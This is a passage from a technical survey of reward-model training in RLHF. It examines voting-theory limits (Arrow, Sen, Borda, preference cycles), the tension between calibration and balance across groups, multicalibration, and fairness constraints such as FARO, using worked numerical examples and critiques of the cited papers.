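The objection may not apply to models trained on ratings. These models learn to predict how good a response is, such as 4 out of 5, so adding 3 to the prediction would increase the loss. Among the eight models, ArmoRM has a layer that predicts ratings and another that combines the predictions into a single reward. The second layer can weight the predictions differently for each prompt, so the objection may still partly apply. Nemotron probably learned from ratings too, since Song and colleagues cite the paper on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, as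 its source. The objection applies in full to FsfairX and RM-Mistral, which Li and colleagues list as trained with Bradley-Terry. It may apply only partly to Eurus, because on some of the data its developers also trained it to give chosen responses positive rewards and rejected ones negative rewards.

ArmoRM's average scores still differed significantly between the two fields in 23 of the 28 pairs, and Nemotron's did in 24. These are the audit's most credible results, but they depend on the assumption that abstracts in every field are equally good responses to their titles.

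## How voting theory's limits differ from the fairness theorems

The fairness theorems assume that labels are positive more often in one group than in another, while voting theory's impossibility theorems concern combining many people's rankings into one. Both imply that a reward can't satisfy everyone, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies.

### Arrow's conditions and numerical rewards

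Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 to human feedback. Several annotators rank three or more responses, and a rule combines their rankings into one. Arrow set four conditions:

- Pareto: if every annotator prefers one response to another, the combined ranking puts it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined order of two responses depends only on how annotators order those two.
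- Transitivity: if response 1 ranks above 2, and 2 above 3, then 1 ranks above 3.
- No dictator: no single annotator's preferences always decide the outcome.

No voting rule meets all four conditions for every possible set of rankings. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model democratically. Developers still have many rules to choose from.

A numerical reward is automatically transitive because numbers are ordered, and ordinary training has no dictator. Annotators usually compare pairs instead of ranking everything, but this only gives the developer less information than Arrow assumed. Ordinary training must therefore violate Pareto or independence, and Bradley-Terry training violates independence.

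In one of Mishra's examples, 30% of annotators rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the other 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Then 55% prefer response 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. These majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, although every annotator is consistent. Mishra doesn't fit a reward to these numbers, but with equally many comparisons of each pair, Bradley-Terry training would give the three responses rewards of about −0.20, 0.27 and −0.07. Response 2 would rank above response 1, although 55% of annotators prefer response 1. Removing response 3 from the data would reverse the order of the other two, even with every annotator's preference between them unchanged.

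### Bradley-Terry training as a Borda count

The flip happens because Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning when a random annotator compares it with another response. It is 42.5% for response 1, 60% for response 2 and 47.5% for response 3. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the Bradley-Terry and Borda rankings match if the data are unlimited, the pairs are drawn uniformly at random, and the model can give each response any reward.

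Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the lowest possible loss, a slight change to the reward of a response y makes no difference. This is true only if

average over other responses z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda count of y.

The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count always gets a higher reward. The equation also shows that the model's predictions for the annotators as a whole are calibrated on average for each response, though they can be wrong for every pair. In the example, the model predicts that 38% of annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, but 55% do.

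Near-duplicates can change the ranking because the average runs over whichever responses are in the data. Suppose the policy writes response 1 in three wordings, and annotators have no preference among them. Response 3 beats each wording 70% of the time, while response 2 beats each only 45% of the time. The extra wordings therefore raise response 3's Borda count to 59% and lower response 2's to 52.5%, which moves response 3 into first place. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who reweight the loss so that responses similar to many others count for less. With a third of the normal weight on each wording, response 2 would rank first again. The weights depend on how the developer chooses to measure similarity between responses.

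Borda can also fail to pick a response that beats every other one head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3 and 40% rank them 2, 3, 1. Response 1 beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but response 2 wins under Borda because everyone prefers it to response 3, which raises its average share of the head-to-head votes to 70%, compared with 60% for response 1. According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and critics object that this rewards blandness.

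A developer who replaces the annotators' choices with majority labels before training gets the Copeland rule instead, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. Response 1 would then come first. Majority labels spoil calibration when annotators disagree, so a developer who avoids them for that reason ends up with Borda.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the 40% in the last example actually preferred the responses in the order 2, 1, 3. If they answered honestly, response 1 would win with a Borda count of 80%. If they instead claimed to prefer response 3 to response 1, their favourite, response 2, would win.

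The same rule applies when the disagreement comes from the instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of these prompts, and the one trained only on helpfulness did so for 52%. The model trained on both did so for 25%, because some harmful answers were helpful enough to score higher overall.

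### Strength of preference

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A minority needs this information badly. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry method would rank responses that mention the grants lower, although mentioning them does more good overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

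Arrow's theorem assumes that the voting rule uses only rankings, so richer information can remove the limit. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) assume that each person has a numerical utility for every response, and they take a weighted sum of these utilities across people. The resulting ranking is transitive, and the order of two responses doesn't depend on a third. If everyone's weight is positive, the ranking also meets the Pareto condition.

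The difficulty is putting different people's utilities on one scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Someone who picks the same response nine times out of ten then counts as caring more than someone who picks it six times out of ten, but the first person may just be more careful. People could also exaggerate, but Wojtowicz and colleagues show that choosing one participant at random and following that person's preferences removes the incentive to misreport.

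### Sen's liberal paradox

Mishra also applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. It keeps the Pareto condition but replaces independence and transitivity with the requirement that at least two people each have the right to decide between one pair of outputs. No rule can meet both conditions for every set of rankings.

Mishra's example has three outputs about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it isn't, and (3) the matter is complicated. Mishra's two rankings don't conflict, because output 2 violates neither condition, but changing one of them produces the paradox. Suppose a cautious annotator ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2, and another, who dislikes evasive answers, ranks them 1, 2, 3. The cautious annotator has the right to decide between 1 and 3, so output 1 is eliminated. The other has the right to decide between 2 and 3, so output 3 is eliminated. Both prefer output 1 to output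 2, so the Pareto condition eliminates output 2 as well, leaving no acceptable output.

Ordinary reward model training gives no individual control over particular choices, so Sen's theorem doesn't limit it. The theorem would matter if a developer promised individual users such control, for example over whether the model may repeat stereotypes about them. Mishra recommends aligning models narrowly to specific groups of users. This resolves Sen's paradox if users receive separate responses and care only about their own, but not if they also care about what the model tells other people.

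### When a reward overrides a unanimous preference

Reward models also have to score responses that nobody has compared, so in practice they can't set each reward freely. In the simplest case, the developer describes each response by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a linear reward can violate even the Pareto condition, ranking a response below one that every annotator likes less.

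Their counterexample has three responses, each with a near-copy. In one version with two features, the responses are a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), and the copies are a′ = (1.99, 1), b′ = (0.99, 1) and c′ = (−0.01, 0.005). Sixty per cent of annotators rank all six in the order a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the rest rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The two groups agree only that c′ is better than c.

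A linear reward could match either group's ranking perfectly, with weights of (1, 4) for the first and (−1, 0) for the second. (The published proof gives the wrong weights for the first ranking, but *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) notes that the error can be corrected.) Bradley-Terry training on all the comparisons gives weights of about (0.27, 0). With these weights, c′ gets a reward of about −0.003 and c gets 0, so the model reverses the only preference that everyone shares.

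This happens because the same two weights have to fit every comparison. The disputed comparisons are between responses whose features differ greatly, so they largely determine the weights. The features of c and c′ are so close that their comparison has almost no influence. A gap of 0.003 would barely affect reinforcement learning, but best-of-N sampling would always choose c over c′.

The proof covers a wide range of convex losses besides log loss. Ge and colleagues also show that linear rules based only on majority preferences violate the Pareto condition. They propose a rule that respects both unanimous preferences and majority rankings. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward could place there without overriding a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. Applying the rule requires knowing which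 preferences are unanimous and which response the majority prefers in each pair, so it is hard to use on sparse data.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that more flexible rewards can still violate the Pareto condition. This holds for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. The counterexample for polynomials needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. For any given set of responses, though, a flexible enough reward reaches the Borda ranking, which respects unanimous preferences. Larger models may therefore do better, but no fixed model satisfies the Pareto condition on every dataset.

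A linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared responses are equally large and spread evenly in all directions. Real responses are unlikely to differ so evenly. Even when they do, the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

Unanimity is rare among large numbers of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that a reward model's failure to follow unanimous preferences matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. In that case, a response that is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another could still get the lower reward.

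Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often this happens in data from the Habermas Machine, an experiment in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They fitted linear rewards with 768 features to rankings from 500 groups. Bradley-Terry training reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of other majority preferences. Their own method, which directly penalises reversals, reversed 0.4% and 1.7%. The same features therefore allowed far fewer reversals than Bradley-Terry training produced. Both methods were evaluated on the rankings used to fit them, so the results don't show how either would do on new responses.

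### Cycles and richer representations

Even a reward that can assign any number to each response can't always fit the data. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle to show why. Two thirds of annotators prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Three equal groups with the rankings 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2 would produce this pattern.

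To predict a probability of 2/3, a Bradley-Terry model needs a reward gap of ln 2, about 0.69. Response 1 would therefore have to score 0.69 above response 2, response 2 the same amount above response 3, and response 3 the same amount above response 1. No rewards can satisfy this, because the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero and these add up to 2.08. The best reward model gives all three responses the same value and predicts 50% for each pair. Its average loss is 0.057 higher than that of a model that predicts 2/3 each time.

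A reward can also fail when majority preferences contain no cycle. If 90% of annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3 and 10% rank them in reverse, every pair splits 90 to 10. Matching that split under Bradley-Terry requires a reward gap of 2.20 for every pair, but the gap between responses 1 and 3 must equal the sum of the other two. Training would instead predict an 84% preference for the higher-ranked response in neighbouring pairs and 96% for response 1 over response 3. The ranking would be right, but the probabilities would be miscalibrated.

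Dong and colleagues ask how this depends on the embedding, the representation of each response from which the model computes its reward. If two responses have the same embedding, they must get the same reward. Let p be the true share of annotators who prefer one response to another, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same in the embedding. The excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a model that knows every p, splits exactly into two parts:

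excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r1 − r2))].

The excess consists of the embedding loss, from differences between responses that the embedding doesn't capture, and the agreement cost, from preferences that the embedding captures but no single reward can fit. In the cycle, two thirds of annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, but only one third prefer response 3 to response 2. If the embedding can't distinguish response 1 from response 3, these average to p̃ = 1/2, and the whole excess of 0.057 is embedding loss. If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, the whole excess is agreement cost.

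Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss for rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than p̃:

excess loss ≥ 2·E[(p − p̃)²] + ½·ℓ²·C, where ℓ = ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

Here C is the weighted share of triples of responses that form a cycle in the embedding, with each majority at least δ above one half. Triples with more lopsided majorities get less weight. As an embedding gains detail, the first term can't rise. For the second, Dong and colleagues prove only that a lower bound on C can't fall, so C itself may rise or fall.

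They conclude that an embedding can be too rich as well as too poor, but their own definitions don't support this if the model fits the data as well as it can. A more detailed embedding that keeps all the old distinctions can reproduce every reward the old one could, so the lowest possible excess loss can't increase. In the cycle, it stays at 0.057 and is only labeled differently. A richer embedding could still do harm through overfitting or poor training, but these are ordinary statistical problems unrelated to voting.

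Their experiments used synthetic preferences and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). As expected, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of embedding dimensions grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. In the synthetic data, each larger embedding keeps all the distinctions of the smaller ones, so an exact fit couldn't produce such a minimum. The minimum there probably reflects how they fitted or evaluated the rewards. Only MT-Bench contains responses from language models, so the other two datasets are weak evidence about how common such conflicts are in reward model training.

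The same split applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still implies a reward for each response, so it can't fit a cycle either. Training the embedding and the reward together doesn't guarantee an improvement. In an experiment on synthetic data, Dong and colleagues alternated for ten rounds between fitting a reward and shifting the data towards high-reward responses, and the excess loss increased.

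To fit a cycle, a developer has to replace the single reward with a model that predicts the preference between each pair of responses directly. The policy can then follow a maximal lottery, which Halpern and colleagues define as a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. In the cycle with majorities of 2/3, the lottery picks each response a third of the time. In Mishra's example, it picks responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. Borda ranks response 1 last in that example, so the choice of voting rule matters a great deal. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to whole policies by training a policy against versions of itself.

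### Comparing the limits

| Result | Premise | What it forbids | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration theorem (Kleinberg and colleagues) | Groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect | Calibration and balance together | Equal base rates or perfect prediction |
| Disagreement between annotator groups | Groups differ in how likely they are to prefer the same response | A group-blind score that is calibrated for each group on every pair | Telling the model the annotator's group |
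| Arrow's theorem | Three or more responses, any rankings possible, no other information | Meeting all four conditions | Giving up a condition, or using comparable utilities |
| Sen's paradox | Two people each have the right to decide between one pair, any rankings possible | Respecting both rights and the Pareto condition | Granting no such rights, or separate responses for people who care only about their own |
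| Linear rewards (Ge and colleagues) | Linear reward, convex loss | A guarantee that the reward respects unanimous preferences | A flexible enough reward, or explicit constraints |
| Cycles (Dong and colleagues) | The reward gaps that the data require don't add up | An exact fit by a single reward | Predicting each pair directly |

A voting limit can apply even when the fairness theorems allow calibration and balance together. Suppose two groups of users both have the cycle with majorities of 2/3, and the developer lists each pair in random order, so the base rate is 1/2 in both groups. A model that predicts each pair directly would give scores of 2/3 and 1/3, which are calibrated and equally sharp in both groups, and therefore balanced. But no single reward can produce those scores, because the majority preferences form a cycle.

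Voting theory's limits don't apply to an outcome reward model for mathematics, because everyone agrees on which answers are correct and there are no votes to combine. The calibration theorem still applies if one group of users asks harder questions.

Annotator groups' preferences can conflict without a voting paradox. With only two responses, majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions and determines which response to send, but if the groups prefer different responses, no single score for each response can match both groups' preferences.

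## Training a reward model to meet one criterion

A designer who can't achieve both calibration and balance can train for one of them. Ordinary training favours calibration, so developers who ignore fairness have in effect chosen it.

### What ordinary training favours

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, ask what happens when a developer minimises the average loss and pays no attention to groups. They compare the resulting score f with the best possible prediction by someone who knows both the features X and the group G,

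f*(x, g) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = g),

which is always calibrated within groups. The excess loss of f is its average loss minus that of f*. They prove that

average calibration gap ≤ 4 · √(excess loss / κ).

For each score and group, the calibration gap is the distance between the score and the actual share of positive cases. The constant κ is 1 for squared loss and 2 for log loss with natural logarithms.

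Among cases in one group with the same score, the calibration gap is the average difference between f and f*. A score with low excess loss is close to f*, so it must be close to calibrated. This argument gives the bound without the factor of 4, which the theorem includes so that it also covers sufficiency. Without that factor, an excess log loss of 0.01 limits the average gap to √(0.01/2), or about 7 percentage points.

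The limit is looser for a single group, because the whole excess may come from that group. If the group supplies a tenth of the data, the limit is √(0.01/(0.1 × 2)), or about 22 points. Liu and colleagues show that small groups really are harder. They construct cases in which every learning algorithm is likely to leave a gap of order 1/√(pn), where n is the number of training examples and p is the group's share of them.

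When base rates differ, the same training moves a score away from balance. Liu and colleagues measure imbalance as the average distance between a group's average score for a given label and everyone's average score for that label. For f*, this is at least

(share of the label's variance that f* leaves unexplained) × (average distance of the groups' base rates from the overall one).

In the refusal example, the base rates of 40% and 20% are each 10 points from the overall 30%. The scores leave 0.09/0.21, or 43%, of the variance unexplained, so the imbalance must be at least 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.043. The scores have exactly this imbalance. Better training doesn't help, because a learned score can get below the limit only by having some excess loss. For randomly ordered comparisons, the limit is zero because the base rates are equal, and imbalance comes only from unequal sharpness.

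Liu and colleagues tested this on census data on 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000. The score was close to calibrated by gender and race, and leaving both out of the model made calibration only slightly worse. The score was also close to calibrated for groups defined by age, education or hours worked, although the training did not require this. More training data reduced the gap in sufficiency but not the imbalance.

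### When a reward model meets the conditions

Liu and colleagues give three conditions for this default to hold: the model is flexible enough, there is enough data, and the features roughly predict the group.

The Bradley-Terry formula restricts what a reward model can express, even when the model is built on a flexible large language model. In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, the excess loss stays at 0.057 however large the network is. Big groups have plenty of data, but small ones, such as the religious groups in PRISM with a handful of participants, have little.

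The condition on features depends on the kind of group. For squared loss, Liu and colleagues split the excess into three parts:

excess loss = error from limited data + error from a limited model + E[Var(f*(X, G) | X)].

The last part measures how much the best prediction would change if it were based on the group as well as the text. It is zero if the text reveals the group or if the group makes no difference once the text is known. Described groups usually appear in the text by name. The text only sometimes reveals user groups, since a prompt may show the user's dialect but rarely their religion.

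For annotator groups, the last part can be large, because the text may carry no information about who is judging. In the 70/30 example, the two groups prefer a response with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, so the last part is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.2)², or about 0.10, and more data does not reduce it. In that case, ordinary training calibrates the score only for the annotators as a whole.

Even overall calibration varies a lot in practice. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several kinds of reward model on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, and finds expected calibration errors below 0.1. It counts each pair in both orders, so the base rate is 1/2. However, it selected training settings partly for good calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 26.7% on the same benchmark for a baseline with 32 billion parameters and 5.2% for its own best model.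 It measures calibration on ratings of bad, normal and good, so its figures aren't comparable with those for pairs. Both papers pool all the data, so their results are weak evidence about calibration within any particular group.

Liu and colleagues conclude from their theorem that if ordinary training tends to produce calibration, then calibration is an adequate standard of fairness only for people who already trust ordinary training to be fair when it has enough data.

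### Multicalibration

A developer who does want calibration can improve on the default with multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration in every group on a list. The list may be long, and its groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), where they argue that it can protect groups with little loss of usefulness.

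The basic algorithm is a loop, which Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, set out step by step. For each group and each score v, the algorithm finds the actual share u of positive cases. It picks the combination of group and score with the largest value of

(share of all cases that are in the group and have score v) × (v − u)²,

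and changes the score of those cases from v to u. It repeats this until every group's calibration error is within a tolerance.

Suppose a reward model gives 400 responses a score of 0.7, and 280 of them are acceptable. The list of groups contains medical questions, questions in a dialect, and all questions. Each row of this invented example has 100 responses:

| | Acceptable | Original score | After step 1 | After step 2 | Final score |
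|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, dialect | 50 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Medical, mainstream | 70 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Other, dialect | 70 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Other, mainstream | 90 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The original score is calibrated overall, but only 60% of the responses to medical questions are acceptable. Step 1 lowers their score to 0.6. (The dialect group has the same bias, so the algorithm could have started there instead.) Of the responses still at 0.7, 80% are acceptable, so step 2 raises them to 0.8. Four smaller corrections then separate the dialect responses from the rest at each score. All four rows end up with the right score, although none of them was a listed group. This won't always happen, because the guarantee covers only the listed groups.

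Each correction lowers the average squared error by exactly the value in the formula. In the example, the error falls from 0.21 to 0.19. If the developer skips corrections that would lower the error by less than 0.001, the loop must end after at most 1,000 corrections, because the error can't fall below zero. Since each correction reduces the error, multicalibration usually doesn't conflict with accuracy in the way that balance does.

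The main difficulty is the amount of labelled data required. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), the number of labelled examples needed for a multicalibration error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε³ when the list of groups is finite. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as much data. The same paper shows that measuring an existing model's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than training a new model with a small error.

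*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives some theoretical support for the idea that a large enough network needs no separate step to correct biased scores. If a network's scores were biased for a group that a small network can recognise, a slightly larger network could include the correction and achieve a lower loss. A network that would gain little from extra size must therefore have little such bias left. However, the theorem assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. In experiments, *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) finds that minimising the loss often isn't enough and that a separate correction step reliably fixes the problem.

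### Multicalibrated judges

In October 2026, *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* applied multicalibration to language models that compare two answers. These judges are known to favor answers in a certain position, longer answers, and answers from their own model family. The paper treats each bias as miscalibration in a group of comparisons, such as those where the first answer is longer.

Its method, CallM, leaves the judge unchanged. An algorithm uses the confidence the judge outputs that the first answer is better, together with a numerical representation of how the two answers differ, to search for groups in which that confidence is biased. CallM then corrects the bias using comparisons that people have labelled.

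The researchers tested CallM on five datasets with between 709 and about 74,000 comparisons. They measured the error in a group by sorting its comparisons by score, adding up the differences between label and score, and taking the range of the running total. Compared with the uncorrected judge, CallM reduced this error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best reductions from competing methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. On the largest dataset, CallM's error for length was 5.6%, compared with 19.2% for the best competitor.

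Some of those competitors use no human labels, so CallM had an advantage. But it also did better than ordinary calibration methods given the same labels in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average and log loss fell by 24%, as one would expect if each correction removes a real error. CallM did less well on the smallest datasets.

CallM can correct bias for some groups that nobody names. The paper proves that a group's remaining bias is small if the representation captures either who is in the group or how the judge's errors vary. If it captures neither, the score can pass every check the algorithm can run and still be biased. Giving the algorithm each comparison's group label removes this problem, and doing so lowered the error in all 14 tests. For length on the largest dataset, the labels cut the error by another 49%.

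All of these groups are defined by traits of the answers, so the experiments don't show how well CallM would work for groups of people. It should work best when the text reveals the group. To use annotator groups, a developer would have to record who made each comparison. According to the paper, CallM's guarantees are also weaker for rare groups.

Another obstacle to using CallM for reward models is that it corrects the score of a pair, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response. The corrected scores may not match the differences between any set of rewards, for the same reason that no rewards can fit a preference cycle. A developer could train a new reward model on the corrected scores, but this might undo some of the corrections.

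Fedorova and colleagues show how much the choice of groups matters. They predict whether a language model's answer is correct, which is also what an outcome reward model does. One of their predictors was calibrated by topic. On computer security questions where it was 70–80% confident, its confidence averaged 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But when the language model's written reasoning discussed several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The predictor's overconfidence in the first group and underconfidence in the second nearly cancelled out, so it looked calibrated on the topic as a whole.

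Adding groups defined by such features of the reasoning lowered the squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks and left calibration by topic about the same. Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can help only if they carry information about the predictor's errors that the existing groups lack. They also stress that they never use the scores for training, so the model has no incentive to change how it writes its reasoning. A reward model that used the same features would create that incentive.

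### Fairness constraints in the loss

To make groups equal in some respect, a developer usually has to accept a higher loss. Choi and colleagues do this with Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO), which adds constraints to Bradley-Terry training. All of the constraints concern p, the probability that the model gives to the response the annotator chose. A developer selects one of three:

- "Demographic parity": the average of p must be nearly equal across groups.
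- "Equalized odds": the average of p must be nearly equal across groups among the pairs that the model ranks correctly, and also among those it ranks wrongly.
- "Counterfactual fairness": the average of p must be nearly equal across groups among people who share some attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age in an educational chatbot.

The third constraint is the first constraint applied separately at each age or level of education. Despite its name, it doesn't concern how the model would have treated someone from a different group.

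The constraints use average probabilities because a count of correctly ranked pairs doesn't change when the parameters change slightly, so it gives training no useful gradient. FARO saves computation by comparing every other group with one reference group, so nine groups need eight comparisons instead of 36. If each group is within 2 points of the reference, any two groups are within 4 points of each other.

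Training then minimises

log loss + Σ λ_k · (violation of constraint k),

where each multiplier λ_k sets the price of violating one constraint. The multipliers start at zero, so the first round is ordinary training. After each round, FARO raises the multiplier of every constraint that the model violates and lowers those of constraints with room to spare, keeping them between zero and a cap R. It then trains the model again at the new prices. After T rounds, it returns the average of the parameters from all the rounds.

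For example, a model might predict the preferences of user groups a and b with 90% and 70% accuracy, so that p averages 0.82 for a and 0.58 for b. The gap of 0.24 exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 by 0.19. With a step size of 10, the multiplier rises from zero to 1.9. In the next round, the training objective penalizes each percentage point of gap above the tolerance as heavily as a 0.019 increase in log loss.

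Choi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the remaining violation is at most

ρ + Õ(R/√T) + O(√(ln(1/δ)/n_min)).

ρ is the error from stopping each round early, and n_min is the size of the smallest group. O and Õ omit constants and slowly growing factors. More computation shrinks the first two terms, but only more data from the smallest group shrinks the third. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, the average of 100 independent values between 0 and 1 is within 0.14 of the true average at 95% confidence. With 10,000 values, it is within 0.014. Grouping people by both race and gender makes the smallest group even smaller. The "equalized odds" constraint needs even more data, because one of its averages uses only the pairs that the model gets wrong.

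The proof also assumes convexity, which neural networks lack. FARO starts each round from new random parameters, and averaging the parameters of two separately trained networks doesn't average their predictions. The formula is a reasonable guide to which factors matter, but a developer should still measure the gaps on new data.

### What the constraints do to calibration

When pairs are randomly ordered, the parity constraint is a form of balance, so it conflicts with calibration whenever the groups differ in sharpness. We can work out the constraint's effect on groups a and b, assuming they are equally large, the tolerance is zero, and the model can adjust each group's scores separately.

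To equalise the averages at the lowest log loss, the model would assign the response it ranks higher a probability of about 0.65 in group a and 0.79 in group b. The correct values are 0.90 and 0.70, so the constraint makes the model underconfident about group a, which it predicts better, and overconfident about group b. Average log loss rises from 0.47 to 0.57. The rankings don't change, so best-of-N sampling gives group b no better answers.

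The classical theorem doesn't cover the "equalized odds" constraint, which sorts pairs by whether the model was right. But the two-line proof gives a similar result when the model's accuracy replaces the base rate. If the model's confidence is calibrated in both groups and the constraint holds exactly, the model must be equally accurate for both. A developer can change accuracy, unlike a base rate, by training a better model.

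Without calibration, the constraint permits unequal accuracy. In the same example, the model satisfies it at the lowest loss by giving the response it ranks higher a probability of 0.8 in every pair. The average of p is then 0.8 among correctly ranked pairs and 0.2 among wrongly ranked ones in both groups, so the constraint holds exactly. But the model ranks 30% of group b's pairs wrongly and only 10% of group a's. This would be a large violation of equalized odds in the usual sense.

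This example also shows why calibration needs checking within each group. The model is right in exactly 80% of pairs across both groups, so its pooled calibration error is zero, but its predicted probabilities are 10 points too low for group a and 10 points too high for group b.

Choi and colleagues report only pooled calibration error, and only for ACSEmployment, a task that involves no text and uses US census data to predict whether someone has a job. The parity constraint reduced the gap in average predictions from 0.037 to 0.007. Accuracy went from 87.7% to 88.9% and pooled calibration error from 0.115 to 0.105, both within the margins of error. The "equalized odds" constraint reduced the gap it targets from 0.112 to 0.073, but the margin of error on the first figure was 0.132. These results suggest that the constraints don't ruin overall calibration, but they don't show whether the scores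 were calibrated within any one group.

### Results on language models

For their language experiments, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models. They tested each reward model on BBQ by choosing the answer it gave the highest reward. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't support either person as the answer, so the right response is that one can't tell. A higher bias score means the model relies more on stereotypes. They also used HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention many kinds of people. For each prompt, the reward model picked one of ten generated responses, and a separate model rated the toxicity of that response relative to one taken directly from the language model. A ratio below 1 means the chosen responses were less toxic.

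| | Original model | Parity | "Equalized odds" | "Counterfactual fairness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ bias, Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| BBQ bias, Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| BBQ bias, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |
| Toxicity ratio, Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Toxicity ratio, Phi-3-Mini | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity ratio, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

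Every constraint lowered the bias score of every model. Under the parity constraint, Gemma's bias score fell by more than half, while its accuracy on ambiguous questions hardly changed (from 63.9% to 63.2%). Toxicity fell a lot for Gemma and only slightly for the other two models.

It's hard to say how much of this is due to the constraints, because Choi and colleagues compare their results only with the original language model. They don't test a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints, which might also have learned to avoid stereotypes, since people tend to rate stereotyped answers badly. This test would take little extra work, because FARO's first round already trains a reward model without constraints.

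The groups also differ between training and testing. PRISM's demographic data describes its participants, whereas BBQ and HolisticBias test how a model treats people described in text. Making a reward model equally confident about the choices of older and younger participants needn't affect any bias it has about older people in a story. The results for Gemma also suggest that the constraints are only loosely connected to the benchmarks, because equalized odds improved bias on BBQ the least of the constraints and toxicity the most. Choi and colleagues also claim that fairness carries over from the reward to the policy, which is a separate question from whether the reward itself is fair.

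### Regularisers from 2025

Two earlier methods add a general penalty to the training of reward models. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, treat reward as a resource to divide among comparisons. Each comparison's share is its margin, a_i = r_chosen − r_rejected. One of their measures of fairness uses Jain's index, which engineers use to judge how evenly a network shares its capacity:

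J = (Σ a_i)² / (n · Σ a_i²).

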